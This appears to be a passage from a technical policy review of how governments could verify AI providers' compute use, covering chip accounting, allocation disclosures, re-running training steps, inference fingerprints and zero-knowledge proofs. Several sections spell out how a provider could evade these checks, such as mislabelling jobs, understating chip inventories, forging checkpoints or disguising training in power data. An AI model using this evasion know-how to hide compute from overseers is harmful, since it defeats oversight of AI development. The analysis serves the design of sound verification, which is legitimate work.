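Security is the hardest problem, because the provider holds the chip and can attack it for as long as it likes. Ansari replies that the protection needed depends on the attacker. A company avoiding a reporting duty would mostly attack the software, which signed firmware and secure start-up can, in principle, protect. A state could open and rewire a chip, but doing so to thousands would be impractical. He therefore thinks it is enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find later, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals. This standard is reasonable for domestic law, where the likely cheat is a company just above a threshold, but under a treaty a state might instead plant a weakness in the design and compromise every chip at once.

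Petrie and colleagues would guard against this by publishing the design and letting experts from rival states take apart sample devices to check that they match it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a certification process modelled on FIPS 140-3, a US standard for devices that protect secret keys. Ansari remains doubtful about the small security blocks, because defences against known attacks may not fit into 40,000 transistors. An enclosure is easier to defend, but the whole system fails if its only guarantee processor fails.

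Providers and their customers may also object that a device that monitors everything entering and leaving a chip could be used to spy on them. FlexHEG proposes releasing only broad statements, such as that a total is below a limit, and keeping the details encrypted. Ansari thinks some conflict between privacy and verification will remain, since a collector that sees less can check less. For compute reports the conflict seems manageable, because the collector needs only a few totals, not prompts or model weights.

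Governments, by contrast, worry that whoever can update the device might also be able to switch off their chips. Petrie and colleagues respond that a version that only verifies claims gives no state new powers of coercion, and that a version that enforces rules could require several states to approve them. A collector that wants accurate reports doesn't need an off switch, so it could choose the verification-only version and avoid much of this dispute.

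A guarantee processor appears to take up little chip area, but nobody has published how much it would slow a chip down by handling all its traffic. Petrie and colleagues expect demand for protecting valuable models from theft to fund part of the development. They suggest starting with modified network cards, seals and cameras on existing servers, which would be less secure but available sooner. The time needed may be a bigger problem. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would come into use only after another four years. For most of that period, providers would still have large numbers of chips without trusted counters.

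## Accounting for every chip-hour

Until chips have counters that a collector can trust, the best way to find unreported work is to compare the time that a provider's chips had available with the time it says it used. This comparison is called the compute balance:

available chip-hours = declared uses + idle time + unexplained remainder.

A provider can keep a job out of its log, but the chips that ran the job still exist, and someone can count them. Suppose a provider has 100,000 H100s. Over 90 days they supply 216 million chip-hours, and the provider accounts for them like this:

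| Entry | Million chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 86.4 | 40% |
| Serving customers | 75.6 | 35% |
| Research and other internal use | 25.9 | 12% |
| Idle time | 17.3 | 8% |
| Unexplained remainder | 10.8 | 5% |

If the provider leaves out a training run that took 20 million chip-hours, the remainder rises from 10.8 million to 30.8 million. To hide the gap, it has to make a second false statement, by overstating another use, claiming that the chips were idle, or understating how many it has. A collector can check the first claim against usage receipts, the second with timed tasks on the supposedly idle chips, and the third against purchase records.

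In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call this compute accounting. They want declared uses to explain so much of the total that the rest couldn't hide a large job, meaning thousands of chips running for several months.

Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation. They take the plutonium a plant held at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what the plant holds at the end. The difference, called "material unaccounted for", is rarely zero, so inspectors have to judge whether it is larger than measurement error would explain. Chips are easier to count than plutonium dissolved in acid. But while inspectors can often remeasure stored plutonium if they doubt a figure, nobody can measure a chip's past activity afterwards, so the collector needs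 records or sensor data from the time.

### What goes into the balance

The inventory should give each chip's type, serial number and location, and the dates it entered and left service. A false date could hide many chip-hours. For example, a provider that had 80,000 chips throughout the 90 days and another 40,000 from the 46th day would also have 216 million chip-hours. If it claimed that the new chips started two weeks later than they did, 13.4 million chip-hours would disappear from the balance, more than the whole remainder in the table. A collector could compare the dates with delivery notes and the site's electricity use.

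The balance can't reveal chips in a data centre the collector doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task, which falls partly to intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, calls unmonitored chips outside an international agreement "dark compute" and recommends limiting their number early.

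Both companies in a rental need to record the rented chips. A provider's available chip-hours are those of the chips it owns, plus those it rents from others, minus those it rents out. If a host deducts 20 million chip-hours as rented to a provider, the provider's inventory should include the same 20 million. If it doesn't, the collector knows to ask those two companies about the discrepancy.

Hosts also have a growing legal reason to know who uses their chips. The US rule on overseas data centres, issued in November 2026, requires suppliers of advanced chips to get a licence if they know a data centre will give companies from China and certain other countries remote access above a set amount of computing power (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has such customers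 and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

The limit applies to one data centre or several linked ones, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts it at roughly 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. A company that stayed just below the limit in each of five unlinked data centres could perform more than 10^25 FLOP in that time without triggering the licence requirement. A collector would therefore still need to add up rentals across hosts.

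Outside estimates can't replace the hosts' records. ChinaTalk estimates that China gets roughly a fifth of its AI compute through remote access. In April it estimated more than a third, but it has since changed its model.

Idle time includes hours when chips are held as spares, under repair, or in new racks that haven't started work. Reporting busy chips as idle is an obvious way to hide a job, but power meters offer a simple check because an idle H100 draws far less than its 700-watt maximum. Short pauses within a job are harder to account for, because the time a chip spends waiting for data from another server still counts as part of the declared job. A provider could therefore declare every chip-hour correctly while doing less of the declared work than it claims, and use the spare capacity for something else.

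Converting between chip types by their peak rates can also mislead, because the right ratio depends on the work. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak rate as the H100 but about 40% more memory bandwidth, so an hour on either chip counts the same even though the H200 can generate noticeably more text. The US rule scores a chip by multiplying its peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so 760 of them reach the limit of 12 million. Because operations on shorter numbers score less, a provider can't change a chip's score much by quoting its 8-bit rate instead of its 16-bit rate.

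A collector can avoid most of these problems by accounting for each type of chip separately. The H100-hours available should equal the H100-hours explained, however much computation an H100-hour represents. The collector then needs to convert hours to a common unit only when adding up the unexplained hours to see how much computation they could contain.

### Estimating use with sensors outside the chip

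A balance can still be wrong if it takes the declared uses from the provider's own log. Baker and colleagues propose checking it with sensors that the provider doesn't control. Electricity meters on the unit that powers each server could show how many chip-hours were active. Tamper-evident packaging, cameras and inspections would help detect interference, hidden cables and unmetered generators.

A chip's active hours don't show how much it computed, because its utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%. Baker and colleagues give three ways to deal with this.

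| Method | Total use | Use that declared work explains | Cautious assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Active chip-hours | Declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation) | The provider's software was efficient, so utilisation was high |
| Power | Operations estimated from power use | Declared operations × the ratio of all operations to unique ones | The provider repeated few or no operations |
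| Physical signature | Active chip-hours | Hours that show the pattern expected of a declared job | Hours without that pattern remain unexplained |

For all of them, the collector first has to confirm that the declared work took place, for example by re-executing part of it.

The chip-hour method estimates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million H100-hours, which implies a utilisation of about 35%. If a collector assumed 50%, the declared work would account for only 21.3 million of those hours. The other 9.5 million, or 31%, would look suspicious even though nobody had hidden anything.

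Assuming 35% utilisation closes the gap but would let a more efficient provider hide training. A provider that secretly reached 45% would need only about 23.7 million chip-hours for the same training. It could use the remaining 7 million for a hidden run of about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the accounts would still balance. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest setting the assumed utilisation at the best level achievable in practice, based on similar jobs and theoretical models, and helping honest providers reach it. Under a treaty, this help would mean giving technology to a rival, although they note that training already commonly reaches about 50%, which limits the possible gains.

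Low utilisation is harder to challenge when chips are serving customers, because a provider may run them inefficiently on purpose to give quick answers. Suppose the provider in the first table reports that it served customers at 10% utilisation but actually reached 15%. It would have needed only 50.4 million of the declared 75.6 million chip-hours, leaving 25.2 million free for hidden work. That is 12% of its total capacity, more than twice the remainder it reports.

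The power method estimates operations directly. The collector measures a chip's power over time and multiplies the energy used by the number of operations the chip performs per joule. A chip that draws 600 watts for an hour uses 2.16 million joules. At 6 × 10^11 operations per joule, it performs about 1.3 × 10^18 operations, or 36% of an H100's hourly peak.

The number of operations per joule is hard to determine because it varies with the number format, memory traffic, clock speed, cooling and age of the chip. For any power reading, the collector may only be able to list several possible amounts of computation, such as one if the chip was training and another if it was serving customers. Baker and colleagues show how a provider could exploit this. Suppose one server could have done 100 units of task A or 200 of task B, and another could have done 200 units of A or 100 of B. The provider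 gives each server the task it does best and produces 200 units of each. It then claims that the servers' tasks were swapped, which lets it declare only 100 units of each and hide half of its work. The collector could prevent this by rejecting any claimed arrangement when the same servers could have done more of both tasks.

The method also has to allow for recomputation to save memory. The strictest version assumes no recomputation, which could leave a quarter of an honest provider's operations unexplained. Baker and colleagues consider banning recomputation but say this would substantially reduce efficiency. The problem doesn't normally arise when a model answers requests, so the power method fits customer use better than training.

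To check a job's physical signature, the collector records how a server's power use or network traffic changes over time and compares the recording with what the declared job should produce. It could find the expected pattern by running the job on a small cluster that it trusts. This would usefully supplement the chip-hour method, because a new technique that secretly raised utilisation might also change the pattern. However, a provider might be able to fit a declared job into fewer chip-hours while keeping its signature, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem.

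The finest measurements would also need the most equipment. A few standard meters can record the power use of a whole data centre, but their readings include cooling and other machines. Measuring each chip may require redesigning the servers to fit thousands of sensors, one between each chip and its power supply. To protect the provider's secrets, inspectors could read the sensors on site under supervision, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear plants. The provider could also take apart a random sample of the sensors to check that they only measure power.

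The UN Scientific Advisory Board says states could verify the amount and allocation of compute today or in the near future. Baker and colleagues are less optimistic. They expect that providers could evade the sensor-based methods until substantial further research is done, and they report no test of any of the three.

### How much a remainder can hide

Even a small remainder can contain a lot of computation. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s running for 90 days perform

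100,000 × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) × (9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second) × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

An unexplained 5% could therefore contain about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. It is well below the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws, so a collector in California might reasonably accept that gap.

| H100s | FLOP in 90 days | FLOP in a 5% remainder | Largest remainder that can't hold 10^26 FLOP |
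|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 32% |
| 1 million | 3.1 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3.2% |
| 5 million | 1.5 × 10^28 | 7.7 × 10^26 | 0.6% |

With a million chips, the same 5% is enough for a training run above the 10^26 threshold. An error rate that is low enough for a collector this year may be too high once the provider has built its next few data centres, unless the threshold rises too. Providers are also buying faster chips, which has the same effect as buying more of them.

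Nuclear inspectors have run into this problem at large plants. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb. If a plant processes 8 tonnes a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times that amount. Better measurement helps, but at some point inspectors also have to rely on seals, cameras and their own presence.

A provider could spread hidden work over several reporting periods. With 100,000 chips, it could hide 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP every 90 days and reach 10^26 in about 19 months. The collector should therefore keep a running total. If the errors in its estimates were random, they would average out over time, and a remainder that stayed near 5% for two years would be a strong sign of hidden work. But the cautious assumptions about utilisation produce a positive remainder every period, even for an honest provider. A running total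 can't distinguish that remainder from hidden work unless someone first measures the effect of the assumptions.

It also matters where the unexplained hours are. If they are a few minutes between jobs on each of a million chips, the provider could hardly use them to train a large model, because training needs many chips working together for long periods. It could still use them to generate synthetic data or attempts for reinforcement learning, since those tasks divide easily into small pieces. Unexplained hours concentrated at one site are much more worrying, and a collector that receives only one total might miss them. Suppose a provider has ten equal data centres, with 1% of chip-hours unexplained at nine of them and 41% at the tenth. The overall figure is only 5%. Balancing each site's account separately would reveal the gap with little extra work.

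### Compute allocation disclosures

Sensors of this kind are some way off, so others have proposed starting with the companies' own logs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project, Dean and Larsen (2026) set out what they call verified compute allocation disclosures. They want to slow AI development by having companies use less of their compute to make models more capable, and outsiders can't check this without knowing how each company divides its compute.

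A company would first log every workload in a single database. Each entry would record the GPU-hours, the GPU type, the time, the user, and either the model or the code and datasets. The log would also link related jobs, so that an auditor could trace an experiment back to the AI agent that launched it. For customer requests, it would note whether the company later used the output for training. It would leave out the text of a request if the company had agreed with the customer not to retain it.

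The company would then convert the hours into a common unit, estimate its idle time, and use both people and AI to classify the jobs. Any work that makes models more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. Dean and Larsen admit that the line is hard to draw. They give the following illustrative split, with another for a company that has agreed to slow down:

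| Use | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle time | 7% | 7% |

These percentages are examples, not measurements of any company. Capabilities work, including customer use that feeds into training, falls from 66% to 20%. Idle time has its own line, but unexplained time does not. The company would instead publish an estimated error rate and a list of discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. A collector would learn more from a line reporting unexplained time in chip-hours, because an error rate doesn't show whether the missing time was on one cluster or many.

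The company would publish a report, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor would verify it. The report would give the split, the methods and the chip conversion ratios. It would also describe about 30 projects that the company had classified as something other than capabilities work, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used.

Drawing projects this way makes large ones more likely to come up. If mislabelled projects used a third of the compute in the sampled category, 30 draws would almost certainly include one. If they used only 1%, a single report would probably miss them. Over a year of fortnightly reports, the chance of finding one would still be more than 99.9%, provided readers recognised a mislabelled project from its description. If they recognised only one in ten, the yearly chance would be about 54%. The company supplies the descriptions,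 so relying on them may be the method's weakest point.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the same sampling formula and concludes that sampling becomes useful with hundreds to thousands of checks per audit period. Thirty descriptions would be well short of that, though they could still discourage careless labelling.

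Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies had a strong motive to cheat, but nobody has tried this in a working company. They also concede that executives could lie, that work could move to compute outside the company or into the wrong category, and that staff could conspire without the leadership's knowledge. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published it quickly and aren't very confident in any given detail.

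Whether 6% is good enough depends on the rule. If it means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities work might really be using 26%. That is nearly a third more than it reported, but still far below 66%, so the slowdown would be real. But for a provider with a million H100s, 6% over 90 days is about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so the same disclosure could confirm a slowdown without ruling out that the company had trained an extra frontier model.

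A rule based on percentages gives companies another reason to understate their inventory. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, uses 30,000 of them for capabilities research, and faces a cap of 20%. If it leaves 12,500 of the research chips out of its report, it appears to use 17,500 of 87,500 chips for research, exactly 20%. The company doesn't have to mislabel any jobs on the reported chips, so an auditor who checked only the logged jobs would find nothing wrong.

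The AI Futures Project's August proposal set minimum shares of compute instead, such as 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research. It would have required companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that secretly used the safety share for capabilities work would have to share its discoveries with competitors, so auditors wouldn't need to judge what every project was for. This seems more dependable than classification, at least for the safety share, but it doesn't address chips missing from the inventory.

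### Whether totals are enough

Cankaya expects that reporting compute totals alone won't be enough to prevent covert AI development. He has in mind an agreement between rival states, with rules such as keeping a model's written reasoning understandable to people, registering every model, running only approved models and banning certain uses. A state could accurately report its total training compute and its split between training and serving while breaking all of these rules.

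He therefore wants evidence of each individual workload, down to every forward pass. Devices called network taps would copy the traffic entering and leaving groups of AI servers. The inspecting state would receive only hashes of this traffic. Later it could pick some hashes at random, and the other side would have to submit the matching data to a secure room inside its own data centre. Trusted machines there would check the data and release only an agreed result.

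*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) presents a design for this kind of tap. The design aims to let a data centre's operator prove that no undeclared workload ran on a cluster. Other methods are needed to check whether the declared work follows the rules.

Cankaya's argument is convincing for the rules he lists. Two companies might each spend 20% of their compute on running models internally, one with an approved model and the other with a banned one, and their totals would be identical. The argument is weaker when the rule concerns an amount. A collector enforcing a cap on training compute needs the total, but it may not need information about individual forward passes if the unexplained compute is smaller than the amount it worries about.

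His own design also needs totals. It includes what he calls resource accounting, which would compare the number of tokens or training steps the hardware actually produced with a simulation of how busy it was. He hasn't worked this part out yet. The design would need it because a record of every job that passed a tap can't show that nothing ran behind the tap or in another building.

Lifland (2026) makes the case for disclosing totals in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, written for the AI Futures Project. He argues that nearly every limit on AI research depends on verifying how a company allocates its compute, even if the limit doesn't mention compute. For example, a government might make companies wait several months before using a new model for their own research. To check this, auditors would have to separate internal work from customer requests,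 confirm that no internal job used the new model, and make sure there were no other chips it could run on. In Lifland's terms, they must verify both that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation and that no compute is hidden from them.

He also gives a reason to look beyond training runs. If a government delays large runs but lets companies continue their experiments, better methods will accumulate unused. Rivals might steal those methods in the meantime, and progress could jump when the government allows a large run. To limit the experiments as well, the government would need a figure for research compute, which a report on the final training run wouldn't include.

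The waiting-period example supports Lifland's claim that auditors need a complete account of compute. But it also shows that a published percentage isn't enough, because auditors have to know which model each internal job used. That information would be in the database that Dean and Larsen propose, but not in the fortnightly split.

Allocation figures may not always be necessary. Lifland himself makes an exception for switching the chips off. The AI Futures Project's August proposal suggests that interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to verify the allocation if the penalties for lying were harsh. That would still produce an allocation figure, but without a full database or constant auditing. A limit on the number of chips a company may own would require a reliable inventory but no allocation figures.

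A proposal from outside the group gives Lifland some support. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, suggested a slowdown that would begin only if automated AI research crossed a threshold of severe risk. Companies would then have incentives to move compute and talent from the risky research to purposes such as serving customers. A regulator would need allocation figures from before and after to tell whether the compute had moved. It would also need to know what the automated research was doing to decide whether a company had crossed the threshold. It couldn't determine where the talent went by counting chip-hours.

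Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who might cheat. Lifland is mainly concerned with companies whose government can send in auditors, question employees and punish lies. Under those conditions, a company's own job records could be good evidence if its inventory is complete. Cankaya assumes that a government and all its companies may be cheating together and could falsify any log they control. A collector in that position would need both the taps and the inventory, because each covers a gap the other leaves.

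The evidence needed to check a domestic compute threshold also depends on the provider's size. A reliable balance may be enough for a provider with 100,000 H100s, but for one with a million, the collector would have to examine individual jobs, even though the legal threshold applies only to a total.

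## Checking declared work by re-running it or proving it

A provider that must account for all its chip-hours can hide a training run only by misreporting how some of those hours were used. It might declare customer requests that nobody sent, or claim that a permitted training run took longer than it did. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* points out that inspectors could confirm from power use and cooling that a data centre is switched off. But if the owner is still allowed to serve customers, inspectors have to worry that the owner is secretly training a model.

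The collector can check a sample of the declared jobs. It needs to know that each job gave the declared result and needed as many chip-hours as the provider claims. Running a job again (re-execution) is much better at confirming the result than at confirming how many chip-hours the job needed.

### Re-running parts of a training run

Repeating a whole frontier training run would cost too much, but training consists of many small steps, and the collector can repeat some of them:

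1. Before training, the provider commits to the code, the data and its order, and the model's starting weights (the initial values of its parameters).
2. During training, the provider regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the current weights and everything else needed to resume, and publishes its hash.
3. The collector then picks random segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next.
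4. For each segment, the collector loads the first checkpoint, repeats the steps on the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

Suppose Meta had split its training of Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million H100-hours, into 10,000 equal segments and saved a checkpoint for each. If 5% of the segments were false, an auditor who re-ran 59 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. This would take about 182,000 GPU-hours, or 0.6% of the run. But the weights in the checkpoints would fill about 8 petabytes, and the other data needed to resume training would take several times as much. Using 1,000 longer segments would cut storage tenfold, but re-running 59 of them would take almost 6% of the run's GPU-hours.

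The starting weights need a separate check. If a provider secretly trained a model for months and declared the result as its starting weights, every later segment would pass. The collector can prevent this by requiring the provider to generate the starting weights from a public random number.

In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed an early version of this method, called proof-of-learning, to help developers prove that they had trained a model themselves. Because repeated runs rarely match exactly, the method accepted any result within a set distance of the declared checkpoint. In 2022 and 2023, researchers used this tolerance to forge checkpoints that passed with less work than real training. If forgery took a tenth of the work, a provider could declare a fake run of 20 million chip-hours and use 18 million of them on a hidden model.

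In 2023, Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea to government oversight. In his proposal, chips would occasionally record a hash of the weights they held, and inspectors would collect these hashes from a sample of chips. The provider would have to show which declared training run each hash came from. This could expose an undeclared run, but only if the provider couldn't tamper with the chips' records.

Later that year, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud published a method called proof-of-training-data. A model usually does slightly better on text it has just seen, so a collector can test a checkpoint for this effect on the declared data without repeating the training. The method caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time, but in April 2026 Ansari still listed this family of methods as requiring research and development. More recent work tries to make repeated runs match exactly,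 which would leave a forger no tolerance to exploit.

### Why the same work gives different numbers

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A GPU splits long sums among many circuits, and the order in which it combines the parts depends on the type of GPU, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests it processes together.

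A tiny difference between runs can change one token and therefore the rest of an answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt across 1,000 runs, even though it was set to choose the most likely token every time.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) makes the order of addition depend only on the size of the calculation. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) instead attributes the nondeterminism to rounding when one GPU program passes its results to the next, and reduces that rounding enough to keep answers from changing. Stable answers are enough for most customers, but an exact check also requires the underlying numbers to match.

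In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) argues that most of the variation in results isn't random. With unmodified software, Cankaya got identical results whenever the GPU model, software, number format, division of the model between GPUs and batch size stayed the same. The exceptions were a few programs for compressed models that add parts of a sum in whatever order they arrive. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the provider would need to log just one extra number per forward pass.

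He also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. It matched a full forward pass of a model with 4 billion parameters, so a collector may not need the same hardware as the provider.

Other tests suggest that providers shouldn't assume a re-run will reproduce results exactly. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) repeated the same inference 20 times, and four of the repeats gave different text because the GPU didn't always do the arithmetic in the same order. The paper had not yet identified which GPU program caused this. *BlockLock* (2026) makes a model's results independent of other requests in the batch, but only after excluding two components that didn't give repeatable results and testing each deployment.

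Making work exactly repeatable can also slow it down. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only a small slowdown for its own inference software. The best measurements for training come from *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, in which Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang tested a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s.

| Method | Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Logging the batch size (Cankaya) | Inference | None from slower settings; one extra number per forward pass |
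| *EigenAI* | Matrix multiplication for inference | 2–5%, according to its developers |
| Thinking Machines Lab's fixed-order programs | Inference | About 20%, as cited by Cankaya |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Training on sequences of 2,048 tokens | 1.6% |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Training on sequences of 8,192 tokens | 8.2% |

The effect on frontier training may be worse. Developers often split each layer of a large model among the GPUs in a server, which have to combine their results constantly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the available exact methods for combining results cut communication speed by 64–89%. They expect a custom program to avoid most of this loss but haven't built one.

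Hardware faults cause mismatches too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At those rates, the Llama run would have contained roughly 300 to 3,000 errors. If these were spread at random over 10,000 segments, exact replay would fail in about 3–27% of honest segments. The collector therefore can't treat one mismatch as proof of fraud, and a provider could pass off deliberate changes as faults.

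### Settling a dispute over one step

Two parties that have trained the same model and disagree about the result can quickly find the step where the disagreement began. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a company that trains a model for a client and an auditor that repeats the training. Each stores its weights in a Merkle tree. If the roots differ, they compare the weights from halfway through the run, then keep halving the part where the disagreement must have begun until they reach the first disputed step. For a run of 100,000 steps, 17 comparisons are enough.

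To get matching results on different GPUs, the company and the auditor both calculate at higher precision than they need and then round. The company also records which way it rounded borderline values so that the auditor can round them the same way. In tests, the results matched exactly on three types of GPU, but the largest model had only 117 million parameters.

*Verde* (2025) lets a referee with little computing power settle such disputes. A search finds the disputed step, then the disputed operation within it, such as one matrix multiplication, and the referee recomputes only that operation. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes the method as already in use, though this is the developer's own account.

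Either method works only if someone other than the provider does the whole job honestly. That is reasonable when a client pays for a small model, but an auditor of a frontier run would need a cluster about as powerful as the provider's. Checking random segments takes far less compute but can easily miss a single false step.

### Checking answers to customers

Checking an answer takes less computation than writing it. A model writes one token at a time, but a checker that already has the text can process all its tokens together. According to Karvonen and colleagues, checking is often three to five times as fast as writing.

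Some methods compare fingerprints, which are short records of the model's internal calculations. TOPLOC, which Jack Min Ong and colleagues published in 2025, records 128 of the highest values in the final layer. The collector processes the same text with the declared model and compares the values. Ong and colleagues reported no false alarms or missed cases in their own tests. Karvonen and colleagues object that TOPLOC uses a single threshold for all models and so misses smaller changes such as quantisation, which stores the parameters as shorter numbers to make a model cheaper to run.

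The Activation-DiFR fingerprint detects 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly from only two tokens, and it requires 25–75% less data than earlier methods.

A matching fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text. A provider could get a perfect fingerprint by running any existing text through the model, even if the model didn't write it. Processing text takes less compute than writing it, so a provider could use this trick to hide training. In the earlier example, a provider declared 75.6 million chip-hours for serving customers. If a third of that work was invented, and processing the fake answers took a quarter of the time needed to write them, the provider would free about 19 million chip-hours for other uses.

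Karvonen and colleagues' other method, Token-DiFR, makes this harder by checking how each token was chosen. The model gives every possible token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the collector start from the same random seed, the collector can repeat the choice. In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched.

When a token doesn't match, the collector measures how far its total fell below the expected token's total. Rounding could explain a gap of 0.01, but hardly a gap of 3. The collector averages the gaps over many tokens and compares this average with the averages from honest deployments.

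Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation within 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that an altered sample looked more suspicious than an honest one in more than 99.9% of comparisons. A small change in the randomness setting was hard to detect when a model ran on both A100s and H200s, because honest results varied so much between the two GPU types.

A collector might also detect missing reasoning tokens this way. In the earlier example, the provider recorded only 2,000 of 10,000 hidden tokens. The collector would replay the answer from the shortened reasoning, and more of the answer's tokens would probably fail to match. But a fingerprint computed from the shortened text would still pass. Neither method can detect a request that was never logged.

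Even a genuine answer doesn't show what else the chip was doing. A provider could declare a batch of four requests while processing a fifth in secret. According to Cankaya, rounding can reveal this, because changing the batch size usually changes the model's internal numbers slightly. But batches of four and five sometimes gave identical numbers, and when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size made no difference. Rounding can therefore expose some hidden requests but can't rule them out.

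*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that existing prototypes leave enough slack for developers to work around limits on training. It suggests, as one remedy, a test that accounts for more than 95% of a chip's computation, which would leave developers less than 5% for secretly generating attempts for reinforcement learning.

Power meters offer a separate way to check whether chips declared for customer use are being used for training. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips repeat the same cycle together, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs while wrongly flagging 1% of inference. It needs only one meter for the whole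 site, taking at least two readings per second.

They also tested eight ways to disguise training. Only one worked: varying the amount of work wildly from step to step, which hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small training experiments, this disguise also nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same result, and sometimes more than tripled it. The results are encouraging, but power readings from a real data centre may be messier than the simulated ones.

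### Proving training without revealing the model

To re-run a job, the collector needs access to the model and data, or to a machine that can read them. A zero-knowledge proof would let the provider keep the model and data secret. For training, the provider would prove that applying the declared method to the committed weights and data gives the next committed weights.

Researchers have so far proved training only on a small scale. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, VeriLoRA can prove a single training step for a model with 13 billion parameters in about 250 seconds, but it covers only fine-tuning that adds a small number of parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Another system, zkDL, proves full training steps for image models with tens of millions of parameters. Baker and colleagues estimate that proving a frontier training run would add about 500,000 times the cost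 of the training.

Proofs of inference cover larger models but are still slow. *Seal, Then Sample* extends to a model with 70 billion parameters and reports about 13.9 hours of work for one inference, although checking the proof takes 46 seconds. The system divides the calculation into 163 parts and proves five of them, so a single false part would have about a 3% chance of being tested.

Most of these systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. They work with exact whole numbers, so researchers first have to convert the model to that form. The difference may be acceptable for checking an answer, but it prevents the proof from confirming that a GPU carried out the declared training exactly.

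### A proposal for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that zero-knowledge proofs could work for frontier training if they covered only small samples of the real calculation. In their June 2026 proposal, the provider would commit to a private description of the training method, the dataset and the starting weights. It would then prove one complete training step on data the collector picked at random, to show that its GPUs followed the description.

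During training, the GPUs would hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer. Separate devices would hash the traffic between servers, so the provider couldn't simply invent a consistent set of results. The provider would also keep the weights from recent steps. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the weights from the last 100 steps would take up 81 terabytes.

The collector could challenge any step whose weights the provider still had or could recreate from a checkpoint. The provider would repeat that step and enter the results into a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which runs a public checking program and proves that it ran correctly. The program would check the results against the earlier hashes and recalculate a random sample of 4,605 entries from most of the large matrix multiplications. If at least 1% of the entries in a multiplication were wrong, the chance of missing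 them all would be about 1 in 10^20.

The proposal addresses several forms of under-reporting. If the provider trained a larger model than it declared, the committed weights or intermediate results wouldn't match the declared model. If it ran extra steps, the network devices would count more exchanges than the record contained.

If it used α times as much data as it declared, Q random checks would detect this with a probability of

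1 − α^(−Q).

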